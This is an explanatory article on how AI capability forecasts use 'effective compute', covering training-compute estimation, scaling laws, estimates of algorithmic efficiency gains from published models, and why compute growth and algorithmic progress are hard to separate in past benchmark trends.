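# Effective compute in AI capability forecasts: how it is estimated and whether it adds anything to the trend

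## What effective compute is and how forecasts use it

Effective compute measures how much computation goes into training an AI model, adjusted for how good the training methods are. It is the product of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs during training, and an efficiency multiplier for improvements in algorithms and data relative to some older method. Forecasters adopted the measure because models improve for both reasons at once, and a single quantity is convenient to project. The unit has since appeared outside forecasting models. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, reports its score in effective compute so that forecasters can use the results directly.

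Anyone with the right documents can calculate the number of operations, but no document contains the multiplier, so forecasters usually infer it from the scores of past models. They often then use it to predict the scores of future models.

### Training compute and what it buys

The unit of training compute (C) is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition or multiplication. Take a language model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and D tokens of training text, a token being a word or part of one. A good approximation is then

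C ≈ 6ND.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

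Many developers publish neither N nor D. For such models, *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, calculates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips actually reach (30–50% in large runs). OpenAI wrote that its ImageGPT model took roughly 2,500 days of time on Nvidia's V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Guessing the utilisation adds little error, but guessing the length of the run or the type of hardware adds much more. Epoch AI therefore gives its estimates 90% intervals of 3×, 10× or 31× in either direction, depending on how uncertain they are.

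Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). The largest training run in its tally, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such growth is easier to handle in logarithms. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or a doubling about every five months. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so forecasters can divide progress into a share from compute and a share from algorithms.

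Compute earns its place in forecasts through scaling laws, the regular relations between the size of a training run and the quality of the result. The usual yardstick of quality is loss: roughly, how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, with lower values better. The best-known law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, has the form

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

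No model can achieve a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. With α = 0.34, using ten times as many parameters cuts the middle term by a little over half. Each further improvement of the same proportion therefore requires multiplying compute again.

Most people want to forecast what a model will be able to do rather than its loss, so they use benchmark scores, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly. A benchmark score tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It stays near the level of guessing at first, then climbs, then levels off near 100%. Predicting capability from compute therefore requires this additional curve, which differs between benchmarks.

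### The efficiency multiplier

Suppose a model from two years ago reached some score with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a new training method reaches the same score with 10^24. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so its efficiency multiplier (A) is 4 relative to the old one. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP on a run with the new method, that run counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is the amount the old method would have needed to match its performance.

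A is always measured relative to a reference algorithm. In the example, the reference is the old method, and the factor of four is the new method's compute-equivalent gain over it. Growth in A over time is usually called "algorithmic progress", but an Epoch AI essay points out that this name is slightly misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training texts also lower the compute needed for a given score, and the measurement does not separate their effect from that of better algorithms. The essay gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a big one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like an A above thirty only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

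Multiplying A by C also rests on a geometrical assumption. Draw score against the logarithm of compute, with one curve for the old method and one for the new. If A is a single number, the new curve is the old one moved to the left by log A, and by the same distance everywhere:

score_new(log C) = score_old(log C + log A).

For A = 4 the shift is 0.6 orders of magnitude, whether the run is a small experiment of 10^20 FLOP or a frontier run of 10^26. This requires the curves to be parallel. Otherwise A varies with scale, and a value from small runs may be badly wrong for large ones. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give reason to think this happens. Most forecasting models still multiply compute by a constant A, because the alternative requires knowing the whole curve for every method.

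### From spending to a date

A compute-chain model works through a fixed series of links. The forecaster projects how much money a developer will spend on its largest training run in a given year, then how many operations a dollar will buy that year. The product is physical FLOP, the C of that future run. Multiplying by the projected A gives effective FLOP:

spending × FLOP per dollar × A = effective compute.

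To forecast capability from effective compute, some forecasters set a threshold, T, and find the first year in which effective compute exceeds it. Others use a capability map, F, a function that gives a predicted score for each level of effective compute. Compute-based forecasts differ mostly in the source of T or F.

Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based the compute threshold on biology, treating the human brain as proof that some amount of computation suffices for general intelligence, and made six estimates of that amount. The medians below are from Epoch AI's summary of the report, and the weights are Cotra's.

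| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
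| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. For the neural network anchors, she multiplied three quantities: the operations the model performs per second of human-speed thinking (centred on 10^16), the length of experience that makes up one training example (the "horizon"), and the number of examples, which she assumed grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, ranging from one second to several years. She also trimmed the low end of every distribution, arguing that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have built such a system.

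All these thresholds assume the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Cotra lowered them for later years as algorithms improved, which is equivalent to raising effective compute: if T is the 2020 threshold, C is physical compute and A is the efficiency multiplier, then C exceeds T/A exactly when A × C exceeds T. Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double about every two and a half years, that the efficiency multiplier would double every two to three years, and that from 2025 spending would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, and the probability of it arriving before 2030 was about 8%.

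Three years later Epoch AI built a similar chain, the Direct Approach, around a different threshold. The closer a model's loss comes to the scaling law's floor E, the more closely its text resembles human text, and the more of it an ideal judge has to read to tell the two apart. The method estimates how long a text would have to fool a judge for the model to count as doing an expert's work, then uses the scaling law to calculate the compute required. Epoch AI based this length on scientific papers, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It then applied a "slowdown factor", with a median of 53, because human judges are slower than ideal ones. Both estimates came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Because the method gives something close to an upper bound, they also shifted the resulting distribution downwards.

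On the supply side of this model, Epoch AI put the cost of the largest run in 2023 at $61 million and the price of computation at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. For algorithmic progress, it used a historical rate from image recognition of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, at which A grows a hundredfold in five years. An identical $61 million run on identical hardware would then count as 2.4 × 10^27 effective FLOP in 2028. The full model multiplies this rate by a guess about how well progress in image recognition carries over to transformative systems, and caps the total gain. It repeats the calculation many times with different draws from each distribution. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of draws in which effective compute has passed T by that year. This gives 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029.

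Cotra's median and Epoch AI's are 23 years apart, although the two forecasts have the same structure. Both thresholds are open to serious doubt, since Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude and the Direct Approach depends on a poll of a few colleagues. But neither threshold came from a trend in AI benchmark scores, so someone who accepts one has learnt something that isn't in any chart of past scores.

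More recent models mostly give up that independence for a better-behaved measure. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, plot time horizon against the logarithm of effective compute. Time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In the simplest capability map, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. Lifland puts most of his weight on a map in which each doubling takes fewer orders of magnitude than the one before. If each takes 0.9 times as many as the last, the value in the first version, then infinitely many doublings take only ten times as many orders of magnitude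 as the first doubling, so the time horizon goes to infinity at a finite amount of effective compute.

In the later AI Futures Model, Lifland set a ratio like 0.9 partly from intuition about how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one. He also relied, with some unease, on how well the curve fits past time horizons. The time horizon at which AI could take over all coding work is also a judgement, and he says that people disagree wildly about it.

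### Choosing a value for the multiplier

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, one of the four main components of her forecast. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because progress on a narrow benchmark that many researchers optimise directly might overstate progress towards a transformative system.

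Cotra's forecast now looks decades too late, and Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Spending and hardware prices stayed fairly close to her projections, but algorithmic efficiency, by the figures the essay relies on, grew about 3× a year where she had allowed for 1.3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×, a gap that compounds to almost five orders of magnitude over ten years. When John Crox put the newer inputs into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

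This is a fair diagnosis of the arithmetic, but the 3× is estimated from the performance of past models, not counted, and other estimates differ greatly from it. A recent best guess from Epoch AI is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

Lifland reached a single estimate in May 2025 by pooling the available evidence by judgement. An analysis of how well language models predict two standard collections of text gave 2.5× to 2.8× a year. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, beat the GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies more than 2.8× a year. Comparisons within Alibaba's Qwen family of models suggested 3× to 10× on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and over 10× in mathematics and coding. Comparing a handful of Qwen models with similar compute budgets but different release dates gave about 4×. A calculation from the falling price of running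 models implied 1,600× at face value, but Lifland attributed most of that to distillation, smaller models trained for longer, and developers tuning their models to the benchmarks.

He gave most weight to the general tests and only a little to mathematics and coding, and arrived at roughly 4× a year. His sources had not allowed for the fact that some innovations bring larger gains in larger runs, so he raised the logarithmic growth rate by a third, which gives about 6.3× a year (4 to the power of 4/3). He said he was highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment. Two other researchers he consulted put the software share of progress at about half, which would mean about 4.5× a year.

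He assumed that training compute grows 4.5× a year. Combined with the software rate, this makes effective compute grow about 28× a year, or 1.45 orders of magnitude, 55% of which comes from software. Without the final adjustment, the total would have been 18×. An educated guess about a single effect therefore raised the headline rate by more than half, even in a careful estimate that explained its reasoning.

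Splitting the total into C and A lets a forecast account for an expected change in compute growth. Lifland, for example, expected this growth to fall from 4.5× to about 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031, as investment reached its limits. Unlike a line through past scores, a chain can include that slowdown, provided the split is roughly right.

### What forecasters can observe

The quantities in a compute chain differ a great deal in how directly anyone can know them.

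| Quantity | Status | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Observed | Developers' announcements |
| Benchmark scores, success rates on timed tasks | Observed, with measurement error | Evaluators run the model on the tasks |
| Training compute of well-documented models, e.g. Llama 3.1-405B | Observed or calculated | Developer's own figure, or 6ND; good to about 3× |
| Training compute of closed models with some hardware clues, e.g. GPT-4 | Estimated | Chips × time × speed × utilisation, with guesses for the missing terms |
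| Training compute of closed models without such clues, e.g. GPT-4o | Estimated from scores | Benchmark results of models with known compute |
| Future spending and FLOP per dollar | Projected | Past trends, plus an assumed ceiling |
| Threshold (T) | Judged | Biological anchors, polls, views on what a task requires |
| Efficiency multiplier (A) | Inferred | Compute and scores of older and newer models |
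| Capability map (F) | Inferred | A curve through past scores and effective compute, plus judgement |

The row for closed models without hardware clues covers some of the best-known systems, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates their compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models where it knows both, then uses the curve to infer a closed model's compute from its score. On models with known compute, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI has to assume that the closed model was about as efficient as the models on the curve. It gave no such estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release, because better algorithms would have made the model's compute look larger than it was. It also gave none for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend heavily on the compute they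 use when answering.

A high score can come from a large C or a large A, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Epoch AI therefore tells users of its database to exclude compute figures estimated from scores when they analyze how benchmarks relate to compute, because including them would mean comparing scores with scores.

Forecasts built on effective compute can contain the same loop on a larger scale. The forecaster takes the past growth of some capability measure, works out how much of it the growth in compute explains, and assigns the remainder to algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress this way, getting about 3.5× a year from METR's time horizons. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise come from a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The forecaster then extends A into the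 future, multiplies it by projected compute, and converts the result into new scores using an F fitted to the old ones.

Direct extrapolation takes much less work. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster can extend that trend to 2028 without knowing how many operations went into any model. If A and F both come from the scores, does the chain predict anything that direct extrapolation does not?

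## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from published models

Whether effective compute adds anything to the trend depends partly on how forecasters estimate the efficiency multiplier, A, from past models. They need each model's release date, training compute and a measure of its performance. Some researchers choose a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes each year. Others fit an equation to all the models at once, relating performance to compute and time. Either method gives a growth rate for A, and published rates range from under 2× to about 60× a year.

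### Holding performance fixed

Fixing the performance requires no theory of how performance depends on compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did it for image recognition, with AlexNet as the standard. They took a series of later networks that learn from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs AlexNet had used, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet's accuracy. (The target was 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.) The training compute up to that moment is

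operations per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes.

EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute to train. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, which corresponds to the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from.

Few later estimates use measurements this good. Hernandez and Brown could count the operations, and since every network trained on the same photographs, better data cannot explain the gain. Small decisions still changed the result. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Many of the later networks reached the target at the 31st pass, when the standard training schedule cut the learning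 rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) to a tenth. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. OpenAI reported that translation between English and French took 61 times less compute after three years, and that a Go program matched its predecessor a year later with an eighth of the compute.

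Retraining a decade of large language models for such a comparison would be very expensive, so later studies take their compute figures from databases and their scores from leaderboards. Aaron Scher did this in December 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. The procedure has four steps:

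1. Choose a threshold on the index, say 30 points.
2. Find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates. The slope is the annual fall in compute.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, from 5 points to 60, and combine the slopes.

Each line is based on only two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2× a year at 50 points to 30,000× a year at 45. Scher weighted the thresholds by judgement, leaving out the highest ones, and got an average of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×. The median slope was 16× a year. After considering other evidence, he expected 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

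The 30,000× line runs through six models released in less than seven months. The first is xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher acknowledges, the field did not make an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme case. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month is an annual rate of 5^12, or over 200 million. Removing the 45-point threshold, which has only about an eighth of the total weight in Scher's average, lowers the result from almost 60× to about 25×.

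One critic argued that the whole result came from models like Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 60× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that this was a large drop in the average for one or two models to cause. The critic prefers the median because unusual models affect it less. Scher calls both analyses reasonable, though he expected 20×, which is much closer to the median than to the average.

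The estimates are also in doubt because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use much more compute when they answer, which training compute figures don't include. Errors in the compute data can also bias the results. Each line follows the models trained with the least compute, so underestimating a model's compute moves the line, while overestimating it usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

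### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher estimates what he calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. A compute-chain model multiplies the compute of a future record-breaking run by A to predict performance that no model has yet achieved. It therefore needs a different rate, the rate at which better algorithms raise frontier performance at a given amount of compute.

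On a chart of score against the logarithm of compute, both rates are horizontal distances between the old method's curve and the new one's. Catch-up progress is measured at a score the old method has already reached. Frontier progress is measured at the new method's best score, which the old method could have reached only with a giant training run that nobody carried out. The two distances are equal if the curves are parallel, but otherwise a catch-up rate may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

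Distillation is one reason to expect efficiency gains in matching old performance to differ from gains at the frontier. It lets a developer match an older model with less compute, but, as Epoch AI points out, it does not produce higher capabilities at the compute of the largest existing runs. Developers who are catching up also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. On the other hand, Scher mentions that better algorithms may be worth more at the frontier if extra compute brings diminishing returns there.

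A single dataset can yield very different estimates of algorithmic progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The least compute used to reach a modest score (15%, after correcting for guesses) fell about 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Progress shared by the whole field was only 7.5× over roughly the same period, and at the frontier compute explained 80–90% of performance. Of the three factors, only 7.5 resembles A, the algorithmic efficiency term in a compute chain.

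### A scaling law with a time trend

Frontier progress involves training runs that never took place, so estimating it requires an assumption about what they would have achieved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took theirs from the scaling law L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β. They supposed that research makes N parameters work like a larger number of parameters, and D tokens like a larger number of tokens, and that both advantages grow exponentially with the calendar:

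N_eff = N × e^(g_N t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

Here t is the number of years since some reference date, and g_N and g_D are the two growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (a/N^α) × e^(−α g_N t) + (b/D^β) × e^(−β g_D t).

Loss can now fall because a model has more parameters, more data or a later date. Given L, N, D and t for enough models, a regression can estimate the exponents α and β and the two rates of decline, α g_N and β g_D. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives g_N and g_D.

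The doubling times follow directly. Effective data doubles when e^(g_D t) = 2, which takes T_D = ln 2 / g_D years, and in the same way T_N = ln 2 / g_N. Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute is

6 × N_eff × D_eff = 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D) t).

The efficiency multiplier is therefore A = e^((g_N + g_D) t), and it doubles every

T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for instance, effective compute would double every 8.

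Ho and colleagues gathered results on three standard text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had all the necessary information. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit, and chose one that explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out data. They set E to zero in most versions because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

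Ho and colleagues' preferred equation implies that better algorithms and data alone double effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or multiply it by 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3). In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, the doubling time is 6.1 months for the preferred equation and 7.5 months for all the main versions of the equation pooled, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months for the pooled figure. At the fast end of that interval, A would grow more than a hundredfold a year, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such rates.

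The same framework can estimate the gain from a single invention. Ho and colleagues let their model assign transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a lower loss than other networks of the same size and date. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the interval runs from 3.3× to 45.7×.

Extending the pooled rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms and data were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×, because nobody in 2014 trained a model big enough to make the comparison. The 22,000× figure therefore comes from assuming exponential progress, not from an observed gain, and Ho and colleagues warn against relying on that assumption over long periods.

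The equation also makes A depend only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. But Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. An average over such different models may still be useful, but a frontier developer's efficiency may be far from it.

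### One scale for many benchmarks

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is only loosely related to what people want from it, and the benchmarks that test more useful skills rarely last long, because the best models soon approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore joins many short-lived benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, s:

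score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The fit can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, provided enough other models' scores connect their benchmarks.

The researchers fitted this equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is built the same way, but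 it has different units and is continually updated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI.

Neither release dates nor compute enter the capability scale. Compute comes in afterwards, through a straight line:

capability = k × ln C + b.

The slope k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods. The intercept b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Solving for compute gives C = e^((capability − b)/k), so if b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

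The researchers estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where differences in capability should come from compute alone. They had three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model whose compute they knew, and found that among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency multiplier therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

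Because k divides the exponent, modest errors in k have large effects on the estimate. Using only the first LLaMA family gives about 5× a year, using only Llama 2 gives 4×, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The researchers are suspicious of the last figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

They also tried three other methods on much the same data:

- **Estimating k from all the models together** raises it to 0.22 and lowers the result to 2.7× a year. The researchers expect this k to be too high, because later models have better methods as well as more compute.
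- **Regressing capability on compute and release date at once** gives 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. Compute and algorithms improved together, so the regression has difficulty dividing the credit.
- **Fixed-performance lines**, like Scher's, give a median of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

Over five years, an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year compounds to about 140×, and a gain of 20× a year compounds to more than three million×. The choice of method alone shifts a five-year projection of effective compute by over four orders of magnitude.

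### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, the first author of both statistical studies, collected the available estimates in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Most mainly concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Three concern post-training, the later stage that turns that model into an assistant or a reasoning model. These three come from a 2023 study of individual techniques by Tom Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and an analysis of early reasoning models by Ho and Arden Berg.

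| Source | Stage | Saving in training compute | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× a year | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), median | Mostly pre-training | 16× a year | none given |
| MIRI (Scher), overall guess | Mostly pre-training | 20× a year | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× a year | 2× to 50× (across model families) |
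| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression on compute and date | Mostly pre-training | 20× a year | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fixed performance | Mostly pre-training | 10× a year | 2× to 400× (range) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Mostly pre-training | 3× a year | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Davidson and colleagues | Post-training | Usually 5× to 30× per technique | none given |
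| Anthropic's policy | Post-training | 3× a year | none given |
| Ho and Berg | Post-training | About 10×, once | none given |
| Ho's own guess | All training | 10× a year | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The post-training rows are the weakest. Two of them are one-off gains rather than annual rates, and Anthropic calls its 3× an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. Developers publish so little about their post-training compute that outsiders can't work out a trend.

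Ho's guess of 10× is higher than his 2024 result partly because it includes post-training. He holds it loosely and says it could easily change. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but Ho doesn't think their designs look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gap, along with innovations that save more compute in larger runs, though he isn't sure these effects are large enough. A direct comparison of two models suggests a lower rate, of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

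### Whether agreement near 3× means much

Some of the best-known figures are much closer together than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is about 3× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at around 3×. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that these three figures describe different things and agree by accident.

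*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not training them. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They then regressed the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they kept only models that anyone can download and run, since competition should hold those prices near the cost of the hardware, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3× a year.

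A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for example by training a small model for much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Running costs can therefore fall quickly even if training efficiency doesn't improve. Byrnes attributes most of the 3× to distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of the largest models and improve as those models do.

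Amodei's figure does concern training, but it is a guess. He started from the rate of about 1.68× a year that his team had published in 2020, which is the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and assumed that progress had sped up since. Byrnes suspects that the figure also counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see its utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that it actually uses) drop from 60% to 40%, and then get it back to 60% through engineering work. The company may count this as a 1.5× improvement in its methods, but an outside estimate of training compute already includes it, because utilisation is one of the terms in the calculation.

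Byrnes thinks that much of Ho and colleagues' 3× comes from a few one-time changes whose benefits grow with scale. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm total less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving roughly into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

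Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and the division is guesswork. Commenters also pointed to dozens of newer techniques that his estimate of the core algorithm barely covers. But he is right in his main complaint that the three figures do not measure the same quantity. Their closeness is weak support for 3× in particular, especially as Ho and colleagues' interval now runs from 1.5× to 64×. The better argument for rapid progress is that quite different methods, each with its own faults, nearly all give central estimates of a several-fold gain per year.

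Other papers often cite these numbers without the distinctions between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools the inference figure from *The Price of Progress* with estimates for training language models and image classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, based on a single 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×, with Scher's analysis among its sources. A catch-up rate suits that paper, which is partly concerned with how soon a small, unmonitored cluster could train a model that once needed a large cluster. But using 60× in a compute chain would mean predicting progress at the frontier from the rate at which other developers catch up.

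## Why growth in compute and better algorithms are hard to tell apart

Different methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave rates of algorithmic progress from 2.7× to 20× a year on much the same data. The estimates can differ this much because training compute grew at the same time as algorithms improved. Past scores therefore show the combined effect clearly but give much less information about how much each contributed.

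### Two causes on one trend

Suppose that a capability measure, such as the time horizon, depends on effective compute like this:

log capability = constant + γ(log C + g·t).

Here t is the date in years and g is the yearly growth of log A. The factor γ is the compute elasticity, the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in training compute with the same algorithms. Now suppose that every developer keeps to the industry trend, so that log C rises in a straight line at a rate c. Substituting that line for log C gives

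log capability = another constant + γ(c + g)·t.

This is a straight line in time, and we can measure only its slope, γ(c + g). Any γ will fit the data if we choose g to give the same slope.

For example, let compute grow 5× a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and capability 10× a year (1 order of magnitude). Then γ(0.7 + g) has to equal 1, and every row of this table fits the past equally well:

| Compute elasticity γ | Growth of the efficiency multiplier | Growth of capability if compute stood still |
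|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | None | None |
| 1.00 | 2× a year | 2× a year |
| 0.59 | 10× a year | 3.9× a year |
| 0.50 | 20× a year | 4.5× a year |

All four rows also give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing 5× a year. The forecasts differ only if that rate changes, so that is when a forecaster needs to know the split between compute and algorithms.

### What models off the trend can show

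Developers don't follow the compute trend exactly. If two models come out in the same month and one used ten times the compute, the release date can't explain the gap between their scores. A regression of capability on compute and date estimates γ from such differences, and there are fewer of them when models lie closer to the trend.

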